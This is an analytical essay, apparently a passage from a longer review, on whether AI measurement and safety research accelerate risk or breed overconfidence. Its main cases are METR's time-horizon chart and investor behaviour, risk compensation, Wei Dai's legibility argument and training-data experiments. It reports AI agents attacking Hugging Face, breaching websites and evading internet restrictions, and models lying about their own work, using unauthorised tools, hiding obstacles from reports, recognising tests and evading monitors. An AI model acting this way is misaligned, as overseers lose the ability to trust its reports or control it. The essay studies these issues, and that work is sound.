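*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) is by someone who wrote one of the tasks in METR's test and is now less proud of having done that kind of work. Safety researchers use the chart of the test's results to plan their work and to judge whether a model could do something dangerous. But the author thinks the chart is more useful to AI companies, their suppliers and investors than to the public, since people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do.

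The post's main evidence is a January 2026 article by two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm. Citing METR, they wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks. Extending the seven-month doubling, they expected agents to do a full day of expert work reliably by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. Because venture capitalists tend to follow one another, the post concludes that METR's chart has probably led to more funding for AI.

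Other investors have used the METR chart too. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, wrongly told readers that the chart shows how long AI can work before it starts making mistakes. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) suspected, based on anecdotes, that the chart had influenced significant investment.

These examples show that investors like the chart, but not that anyone invested more because of it. Sequoia may have wanted a graph to support a bet it had already made. It also used the slower seven-month figure, although Rein had said in September 2025 that four months fitted recent models better. The exact rate may have mattered less to its argument than the upward trend.

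### The comparison with Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate and predicted this would continue. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that his prediction helped make itself true. It quotes Moore saying in 2000 that his law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly, so they all invested enough to keep up. Carver Mead, who coined the name "Moore's law", said in 1992 that Moore's curve was about "what you're allowed to believe".

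If AI works the same way, a company that sees the time horizons of its rivals' models double every four months will treat anything slower as failure and spend whatever it takes to keep up, even if nobody trains on METR's tasks.

A commenter on *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* thought the trend was closer to a law of physics. Scaling laws relate a model's abilities to inputs such as its size and the computing power used in training, regardless of what anyone wants. But how much computing power a company buys depends on its managers and investors. Rein himself sees the trend as something like an economic model, in which competing firms spend resources training better models. On that view, beliefs could affect the pace of progress.

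A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in another online discussion, gave a better reason to doubt the comparison. Moore's law probably sped up chipmaking because companies could plan for the next generation of chips, and planning for the next time horizon is much harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look the same on the chart. A company that used the chart as a schedule would therefore misjudge how much work each step needed. This argument does less to answer the worry about money, because investors can bet on the trend without planning each step.

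The dates also count against the strongest version of the charge. Rein recalls that his colleague Ben West drew the first version of the graph in December 2024 and that it already showed a four-month doubling time. METR didn't publish the paper until March 2025, so the chart can't have caused that acceleration. *metr time horizons now 10x year* links the faster pace to spending on reinforcement learning and predicts that progress will slow once that spending makes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

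However, the chart might have helped to keep up the pace of progress. If it acted as a self-fulfilling prophecy, like Moore's law, it would have kept growth steady when growth would otherwise have slowed. Steady growth after March 2025 is therefore consistent both with the chart having had this effect and with it having had none.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up again after October 2025, to about 1.9 times its earlier rate on the company's own index. According to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR thought that by October 2026 most of this acceleration came from using AI to do AI research, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. If the economists are right, what persuaded people to spend matters more. The chart may have helped persuade them, as may rising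 sales and fear of competitors.

### The defence

The METR researcher accepts that, amid so much excitement about AI, it is hard to draw attention to something like the time horizon without adding to the excitement. But companies already believed in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and were openly aiming for it, while the public did not believe it was close. The researcher thinks the time horizon chart mostly shows the public what companies already believed, and that policymakers can use it, as can companies in their own safety policies.

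Some evidence suggests that measuring AI progress draws attention to it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart, but quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus describes a wave of alarm on social media when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026.

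A more recent METR report had a similar effect. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, although it was consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. He was surprised that METR's own team hadn't expected the findings either, which suggests that even people who study AI for a living may learn from measurements what companies already know.

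Investors complicate the researcher's division between insiders and outsiders. Most of them know about as little as the public does about what goes on inside AI companies, but they help pay for the next training run. If outsiders learn from the chart what insiders already believed, investors learn it too.

The researcher also doubted that more capable agents would cross a dangerous threshold soon, because agents had misbehaved a little less than expected. That is less reassuring after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

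### Three predictions

To judge how much harm the chart might do, the researcher described what the world would look like if the chart's main effect were to drive investment in recursive self-improvement. Companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic, meaning better at carrying out long tasks on their own. Businesses would choose which models to buy based on time horizons. Public or leaked roadmaps would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

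**Requests for advice.** The researcher implies that companies haven't asked METR how to improve their models, and METR's staff are better placed than outsiders to know. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the major companies give METR free computing credits in exchange for help with testing their models, which is different from asking how to improve them. But a company could aim for a higher score without asking anyone. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks have public descriptions and that training on cybersecurity contests would probably help.

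The newspaper article also claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's" scores, though it gives no example. A commenter in the METR researcher's discussion, writing as an employee of an AI laboratory, disagreed. The commenter said the laboratory had its own reasons to care about long tasks and about AI research, and that METR's benchmark "has nothing to do with it". One employee may not know what executives say to investors, but documents from several companies support the claim that they rely on their own measurements:

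- OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports how often agents complete its own research tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.
- Google published a similar chart when it launched its Gemini Argon model, according to Naam.
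- Anthropic's launch document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that AI was making its research at least 1.5 times as fast, according to Zvi.

The internal figures are much lower than METR's. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, about 4 hours at the same success rate. METR chooses tasks that a computer can score, while real research is messier. A company with its own data has little reason to consult the chart, but an outside investor might rely on it and overestimate what agents can do.

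**Customers' choices.** The laboratory employee said ordinary users don't know or care about benchmark results. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argues that a record horizon won't by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI.

Even customers who wanted to choose a model by time horizon would struggle to do so. In mid-2026 METR's page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The figures it does have can be very uncertain. In notes published by METR, one of the chart's main authors puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

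The chart shows the trend more reliably than it shows each model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Investors betting on the whole industry mostly need the trend, while customers need the horizons to compare models, so the chart could affect investment a good deal without affecting what anyone buys.

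**Roadmaps.** OpenAI and Google presented their figures as results, not targets. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* collects examples of the chart's influence and doesn't mention a roadmap, though its author believes that some companies aim for higher horizons. The closest thing to a target is the habit of reporting success by task length. Once a company does this every few months, readers will expect each figure to beat the last. OpenAI says nobody should take its reports as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. It isn't clear whether OpenAI got the idea of sorting tasks by length from METR.

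If the defence is right, policymakers should also use the chart, but the evidence that they do is no stronger. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* cites the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that used such evidence to call for "proactive governance". The author accepts that governments seem to be learning from the chart but isn't sure they draw good conclusions. METR has used the trend in its own risk assessments, for example to argue that development beyond GPT-5.1 would pose little risk of certain kinds for the next six months. This shows that the trend is used in safety work, but not that it has helped a government make a better decision.

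### What missing signs can prove

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the chart mainly drives investment. They put the chance of seeing at least one of the three signs by now at 60% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Seeing none should lower their estimate to about 31%. But companies usually keep roadmaps and requests for advice private, so the chances of seeing a sign may be lower. If they are 20% and 5%, the estimate falls only to about 46%.

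A sign that measurement sped up AI progress wouldn't prove that it did. A company that already planned to build better agents might put a 16-hour horizon in its roadmap because the number was convenient.

The test also checks a stronger claim than critics need to make, because the chart could mainly inform the public and still bring dangerous AI somewhat closer. None of the three signs involves investors, although critics have the most evidence about that group. A memo showing that a fund changed its mind after seeing the chart would be far more informative than another article that reprints it.

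Even a small effect on investment could matter, so it helps to compare it with the chart's benefit. In the earlier estimate for ChatGPT, 1% more investment made progress 0.3% faster. If the chart raised investment by 1% for a year, it would bring AI about one day closer. With five years left to prepare, that is about 0.05% of the time, so the chart would be worthwhile if it made people's preparations 0.05% more effective. If it raised investment by 10% for three years, the loss would be about 33 days, or 1.8% of the time. It is easy to believe that the most widely shared chart in AI has improved preparation by 0.05%, but we would need some evidence to believe it has done so by 1.8%.

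### Publishing with less hype

METR made several choices that could limit the harm. According to the researcher, METR doesn't publish a leaderboard or colour the models by company, which makes the chart less useful for comparing companies. It also keeps many tasks private, though mainly so that models can't learn the answers in training. The original paper discusses risks in several places, and METR has since published caveats and follow-up studies. The researcher also considered publishing less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none of these appealing for now.

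METR can't control how others use its numbers. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes them as a benchmark, and anyone can colour the dots by developer. The chart also names each model, so most readers who follow AI already know which company made it.

Measurement can also reduce hype. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Sceptics seized on this result, much as investors seized on the time horizon. METR later estimated a speedup of about 20%. An organisation that publishes whatever it finds will sometimes encourage investors and sometimes discourage them, although the results have mostly been encouraging while AI has been improving this fast.

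*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that it would be better for METR to spend more of its effort on tests that imply how AI should develop. Its example is METR's work on monitorability, which measures how easily a monitor can catch an agent doing something it shouldn't. A company that competes on such a test makes its AI easier to supervise. But this work is hard to separate completely from measuring general capabilities. In an experiment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents attempted a hidden task alongside one from METR's existing set of capability tasks, while another model watched for signs of the hidden task. The result depended on how capable both the agent and the monitor were, so METR still had to know something about their general capabilities.

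### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano defended this kind of work in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. He argued that telling people what language models and agents can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment, because developers and policymakers prepare better when they understand what is coming. He was willing to share test results, the tasks themselves, and even small improvements in agent design if these were hard to separate from the results.

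He thought faster progress on agents might be neutral or even good. Agents built on language models break a problem into steps that people can read, which he considered safer than training one large system to produce the right result by means nobody understands. He also worried, as he did about RLHF, that holding agents back now could lead to a more sudden leap later.

The argument about readable steps depends on models writing down what they are actually doing. Rein worries that a future model's written reasoning could seem safe while the model reasons in some hidden way. If that happened, the advantage Christiano saw in agents would shrink, and speeding up their development would be harder to defend. It would not affect his argument that people need to know what AI can do.

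Christiano's case is also stronger for results than for methods. Rivals can learn from a time horizon that something is possible, but an interpretability finding may show them how to build it. Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep this information secret, and Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Still, the company was willing to let rivals read that AI was roughly doubling the pace of the company's progress.

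## Does safety work make people careful or overconfident?

Safety research changes how dangerous people think AI is. If a model passes its safety tests, users may check its work less carefully and its developer may release it sooner. Researchers call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes. A test that reveals a serious flaw can instead make users and developers more careful.

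In the simplest version of the worry, the total risk is the chance that a company deploys a system multiplied by the chance that the system causes a catastrophe if deployed. Suppose a company is 30% likely to deploy a system that would then have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 6%. Safety researchers then reduce the 20% to 10%, and the reassured company becomes 70% likely to deploy. The total risk is now 7%, so the research raised it slightly even though it made the system safer. The research would have reduced the total risk only if the chance of deployment had stayed below 60%.

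These numbers are illustrative, but in general the total risk rises only if the chance of deployment grows by a larger factor than the danger falls. If the company had already been more than 50% likely to deploy, halving the danger could not have raised the total risk, because the chance of deployment can't go above 100%. So the argument matters most for systems that a company would otherwise probably have held back.

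As in the dangerous valley, a company can release a system too early without being overconfident, but overconfidence can leave even the company worse off. Suppose the same developer gains 10 units from a release and loses 100 in an accident. Safety work cuts the true chance of an accident from 20% to 15%, but managers see impressive test results and believe it is only 5%. They release the system, and the developer loses 5 units on average.

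False confidence is most likely when advanced systems fail for different reasons from earlier ones. For example, early household robots might sometimes injure children, and nobody would buy them until engineers fixed the fault. The fix would also make stronger robots safer if they would otherwise have the same fault in a worse form. But if stronger robots were dangerous for a new reason, such as behaving well only when they recognise a test, the fix would give the company a profitable product and a good safety record without reducing the later danger.

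The calculation also leaves out the benefits of deployment and what happens if the company holds back. Suppose that whenever the company holds back, there is a 50% chance that a rival deploys its own system, which is 20% likely to cause a catastrophe. Before the research, the rival adds 7 percentage points of risk (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2), for a total of 13%. After the research, it adds 3 points, for a total of 10%. The research that seemed harmful now reduces the total risk, because it makes the company more likely to deploy its safer system in place of the rival's more dangerous one.

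### Problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai makes a similar argument about time. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow deployment before it is solved. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value for reducing existential risk, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

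He thinks that for most AI companies, a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons is a legible problem. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because most people who hear an example will decide it isn't a real problem. His follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), lists several anyway. One is that AI may need to be good at philosophy before people can rely on it for safety research. Another is people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

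Suppose a system has a visible problem with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. It also has a hidden problem with a 20% chance, which other researchers are reducing by one percentage point a month. The visible problem will take 18 months to fix, or 12 if more safety researchers work on it. Whether they should depends on what the company does in the meantime:

| The company's policy | Risk at release without the extra researchers | Risk at release with them |
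|---|---|---|
| Wait until someone fixes the visible problem | 2% | 8% |
| Release after 12 months in any case | 17% | 8% |

If the company waits, the extra researchers bring the release forward by six months and quadruple the risk, but if it doesn't, they cut the risk by about half.

Many commenters on Wei Dai's post doubted that companies wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to lead companies to deploy a system even if they had clear evidence of a 20% chance of catastrophe.

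Wei Dai answered that his argument still works if you replace "legible" problems with problems that are likely to delay deployment. This is a good reply, but it makes the conclusion much narrower, because a problem can be obvious to everyone and still not delay deployment. He says he came to the argument while trying to understand why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One commenter thought Carlsmith's case showed what was wrong with the argument. Carlsmith would help write the model spec, which describes how a company wants its AI to behave, and the commenter considered it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down over a poor one. On this view, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without Carlsmith, but with a worse spec. If so, his work would be worth doing by Wei Dai's revised test.

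The same commenter thought the best time to work on a danger may be when it is most legible, since researchers can then study it in real systems instead of guessing. Wei Dai summarises a related argument in Christiano's defence of RLHF, that people may have to solve some legible problems to gain the knowledge and skills they need for less legible ones. Dai would ask Christiano whether any less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

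People who accept the whole argument may also disagree about which problems leaders can already see. A commenter suggested that researchers who work on current models often believe their work addresses problems that company executives and policymakers will recognize only later, so they are preparing solutions for when leaders need them. Wei Dai thinks most of those problems are already visible, and doubts that leaders will ever notice some of the philosophical ones.

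Mistakes about this can do harm in both directions. One reader who had been thinking about how to stop AI from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons wrote that the post had made them care slightly less about the subject. If companies would have waited for better protection against such weapons, caring less may be sensible. If they would have released their models anyway, the post drew attention away from a serious danger.

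### Whether good things are good

In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, the researcher John Wentworth was suspicious of this kind of reasoning, whose pattern he described as "if we improve something, people will respond badly, so we shouldn't improve it". He said the standard reply is that "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to work on the bad response instead of giving up the improvement. For example, if safer models make companies careless, people could push for stricter rules on deployment while continuing to make models safer. Wentworth added that he didn't necessarily endorse either reply.

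Wei Dai asked Wentworth whether he was equally suspicious of the argument against capabilities research. Wentworth thought that argument depended less on other people's mistakes, because capabilities researchers directly build something dangerous. But a theorist may publish an idea that only later helps someone build a stronger AI. Wei Dai argued that even a finished system does harm only if people deploy it too early or fail to secure it. Supporters of capabilities research also say that good things are good. Since nearly everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and highly capable, they could claim to be supplying the capability and trust others to supply the safety.

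The saying therefore can't show that safety research is acceptable and capabilities research isn't. Someone who wants to separate them has to explain why people will respond better to one than to the other. One plausible explanation is that a safeguard can prevent harm even if nobody changes their behaviour, whereas a more capable model gives people more power to do harm, and someone else has to supply the safeguard. But this is only a likely difference, and it may not hold for a particular safeguard. The saying is more useful as a starting point, since applying it requires critics to describe the bad response and give some reason to expect it.

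Wentworth's own objection to some safety research is that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. This objection doesn't depend on anyone becoming overconfident. His main example is RLHF. A model that learns to please human raters might learn to hide its mistakes from them. That harm would be direct, and it would remain even if every company and government responded perfectly.

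### Trust in researchers and companies

Most of the ways Christiano imagined his work could do harm involved trust or influence. For example, it could give careless projects social cover, which would make it harder for the world to agree to block them. He also worried that his presence might make alignment look like "a confused mess with sloppy standards", or make people feel that someone had the problem under control.

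Some of these harms would occur only if Christiano were respected, while others would come from the field looking weak. A company could look responsible because of a researcher's sound and widely admired work, even if it uses little of that work. Poor work might not reassure anyone, but it could lead policymakers to dismiss the next person who warns them.

Safety-washing does harm by giving people confidence that the evidence doesn't support. The benchmark study *Safetywashing* was about companies presenting general improvements as progress on safety, but a company can also mislead people by describing real safety tests too favourably. *GPT-6 Astra*, a forum post about OpenAI's flagship model, makes roughly this complaint about the model's system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. The post argues that the card contains several unjustified claims, including that Astra can't do steganography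 (hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary). It also argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

Good behaviour in tests can be a warning sign if the model knows when someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave about 5% of the time. If the next version recognises nine tests in ten, they will see only 1%, even though it misbehaves just as often in ordinary tasks. The developer could report both figures honestly and still give people false confidence. This is different from deliberate safety-washing, and it's easier to correct if the developer also reports how often the model seems to recognise a test.

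Warnings that don't come true can also make people trust researchers less. Suppose a legislator thinks a research group is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful group's warnings turn out wrong 20% of the time, and a careless group's 60%. After one wrong warning, the legislator should think there is a 25% chance that the group is careful. After two, the chance is 10%.

It is hard to tell which warnings were wrong, because no harm follows either a false alarm or a warning that led a company to fix a dangerous flaw. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating in advance what they expect if nobody acts. Trust in a warning also depends on what people compare it with. A legislator who checked only the dates in Amodei and Leike's early forecasts of AGI would trust them less, while one who compared those forecasts with everyone else's might trust them more.

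Governments sometimes respond to concerns about AI safety. According to an article published by his office, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass a bill requiring AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. He said this was because advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies". The European Union, according to the same article, had just gained powers to inspect models due for release, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

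Lieu was talking about attacks that had already happened, so his remarks are better evidence for the influence of incidents than of research. But monitoring can help people discover and understand incidents. A safety team that catches its company's models misbehaving may therefore do more to make lawmakers careful than one that publishes a reassuring average.

### Releases that OpenAI delayed or dropped

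In several decisions in 2026, safety findings affected a release. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of what it might be able to do in cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI calls this level of ability Critical, and Astra was its first model to reach it.

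Astra still came out on 3 September, 27 days after Axios reported the delay. Before the launch, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity features. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. It presents this work as preparation for a safe release.

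This fits both sides of the deployment argument, because the findings made OpenAI more careful and the safeguards made it willing to release Astra, its most dangerous model so far. Whether the total risk rose depends on how likely OpenAI was to release Astra without the safeguards, and how much they reduced the danger. OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also says its later tests indicate that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

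The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a stronger example of safety work making people careful. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but dropped it in late September because researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision.

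Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* gives the fullest account of the decision and calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It had also become less lazy. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and getting it to persist with difficult tasks.

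OpenAI's decision is some evidence against the commenters who doubted that visible problems delay anything. However, the faults also mattered commercially, because a business that asks an AI agent to update its accounts doesn't want it to use unapproved tools and then lie about what it did. The decision is therefore only weak evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back a model with a danger that customers didn't notice or mind.

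The announcement also came after several incidents over the summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and organisations including the Australian government and the United Nations had discovered that OpenAI's agents had gained access to their websites. A week before the announcement, the company had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. The tests may have been decisive, or the incidents may have made OpenAI unusually cautious about a model it might have released a year earlier. The public accounts don't show how much each mattered.

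The caution also did not last long. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new model. By the launch, OpenAI had also resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't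 show how much OpenAI had fixed since 6.1. But OpenAI dropped 6.1 partly over its honesty about its own work, and on one measure of that honesty 6.2 was still worse than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

Holding back a release doesn't remove all the danger either, because a company could still cause a disaster during its own experiments. Mint notes that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. The deployment calculation counts only harm after deployment, so it misses attacks by models in training or testing.

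### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Axios reports, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training of powerful models if their abilities went beyond what the company could control. The change came in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Anthropic explained the change by the effect of one developer pausing by itself. Someone who expects a less careful rival to take over the market could favour dropping the promise even without any new confidence in Anthropic's safeguards, so the withdrawal need not mean that years of safety research had made the company overconfident.

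Anthropic changed a promise, which doesn't show that it released anything it would otherwise have held back. Nor do we know whether it would have kept the promise under pressure. A clearer example of safety work serving as a reason not to slow down came in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, days before OpenAI paused some of its own work. That confidence could have been justified if Anthropic's measures were better. Mint reports that by late September both companies were calling on the industry to slow down and said they would moderate their own pace.

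## What methods can test such claims

Nobody can rerun history to see whether OpenAI would have released Astra without its safeguards, or whether companies would have built popular chatbots without RLHF or raised less money without METR's chart. But people can separately test some of the steps between a paper and a disaster. They can train two models on different texts, trace a finished technology back to the research behind it, or read the letters of the people who made a decision.

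### Training models on different texts

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same, so any difference in the result should come from the change. This method suits causal links that run through machines, because researchers can train the same kind of model several times but can't rerun a company's decisions with one thing changed.

Experiments could test the claim that writing about dangerous AI teaches later models to behave dangerously. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that a model trained to predict a blog post about AI with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He wanted researchers to measure this effect in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale, and finally persuade a company to try the remedies on a large scale.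 In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he describes the idea as still "pretty hypothetical".

One of Turner's readers pointed to an Anthropic study in which training on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) made a model more likely to cheat this way. Another reader suggested giving a small finished model extra training on gloomy essays. Turner replied that researchers already had similar evidence, and that he would rather know whether the effect stayed strong when such text was scattered through a model's original training data.

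Tice and colleagues, who name Turner's writing as one of their main influences, ran that experiment. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. For the test, they used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety into 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and a choice of two actions. For 2,671 of the questions, they used other models to write thousands of short documents about an AI in a similar situation. They asked every question in eight formats, because small models often favour whichever answer comes first.

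As described earlier, Tice and colleagues mainly compared models given extra documents about good or bad AI throughout their training. They also tested removing AI material, and adding the documents about bad AI only near the end. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after the models were trained as assistants. The "after" figures were measured with a prompt instructing the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

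| What the model read about AI | Before assistant training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Web text with most AI material removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI, throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| The same kind of documents, only in the last 9% of training | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| The same kind of documents, only in a short final stage | 73.5% | 42.6% |

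The model trained on data with most AI material removed comes closest to a world in which people had written less about AI. It chose badly about 14 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, but assistant training reduced the gap to about 6 points. Besides safety research, the filter removed general discussion of AI and unflattering mentions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, flagging 9.3% of the web text in total. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of safety papers from that of films and news. On a separate personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance, and Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

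The timing of bad documents in training seems to matter more than their number. The models trained on them only near the end saw a tenth as many but made bad choices far more often, and much of the harm remained after assistant training. Developers, not people who post essays online, decide what a model is trained on last. This supports the disclaimer Turner added to his essay at a reader's request, where he advised people to change how they train AI, not what they say about it.

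The amount of text involved also makes it hard to apply the result to a single publication. The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about misbehaving AI, equivalent to 550,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each. That raised bad choices by about 6 points before assistant training. If every paper contributed equally, one paper would add about 0.00001 points, and less in a larger training set. But the effect may not be proportional. Tice and colleagues cite data-poisoning research that found an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents to corrupt a large model as a small one. They don't know whether a fixed number would also change how a model behaves in their scenarios.

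Real papers differ from the synthetic documents in content too. The researchers generated the documents to match particular test questions, which may explain much of the documents' effect. Stories about kindly AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well. A safety paper usually describes bad behaviour to help prevent it, and many of the documents that improved behaviour also showed an AI considering a bad action before rejecting it. So a paper could do some good and some harm at once. The researchers also trained each version only once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Their error bars cover changes in the wording of the questions, but not the differences that might appear if they trained the same model again.

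It is also unclear how far the results apply to the best models. The AI Futures Project's *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling* argues that the text a model is first trained on has a minor influence on its alignment, and that later training matters much more. The group has an interest in the answer because it wrote *AI 2027*, the takeover scenario that inspired one of the test questions. The experiment gives some evidence against this argument, because models with identical assistant training had very different results. But that training was simple by large companies' standards. For example, it didn't include reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, one of the two later stages that the AI Futures Project says matter.

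*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support to the view that what a model reads early in training has lasting effects. The study looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to a persona, such as a particular character trait. Patterns taken from a model before its assistant training could still push the finished model towards the same persona. The study covered four personas in two families of models. It didn't identify which texts had produced the patterns, which an author worried about a paper's effect on models would want to know. Most of the follow-up work listed in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is about what developers can add, remove or label in training data. That work is useful for making models safer, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone should have withheld a paper.

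One of Turner's readers doubted that the writing could have been a mistake even if the effect is real. The reader argued that if ordinary human text makes models dangerous anyway, people need to discuss the danger to fix it. Silence would have been best only if human text were safe apart from the warnings, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already ruled that out. This is a good argument against regretting the whole genre, but it treats the effect as all or nothing, whereas the experiment suggests that a model can get gradually worse as the number of bad documents grows. Another reader proposed that websites block the programs that collect training data but leave the discussion open to people, which would sacrifice less than silence.

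Researchers could also run controlled experiments on people. They could show METR's chart to half of a group of investors, then ask the whole group how much they would put into AI. That would test whether the chart changes what investors say, but not what they do with real money. A safety organisation could also randomly choose which of its minor results to publish at once and which to publish a year later, then count how often capabilities researchers used results from each group during that year. With 20 results in each group, however, chance alone could easily lead to four being reused in one group and two in the other. No organisation would randomise when it publishes the results it considers most dangerous, so the experiment would not cover them.

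### Tracing a technology back to research

When a technology already exists, people can trace it back to the advances that led to it. The US Department of Defense did this in the 1960s in Project Hindsight. Teams of scientists and engineers compared 20 weapons systems and other military equipment, such as the Minuteman 2 missile, with the systems they had replaced. They listed the advances (which they called "events") behind each improvement and classified each advance as science or technology.

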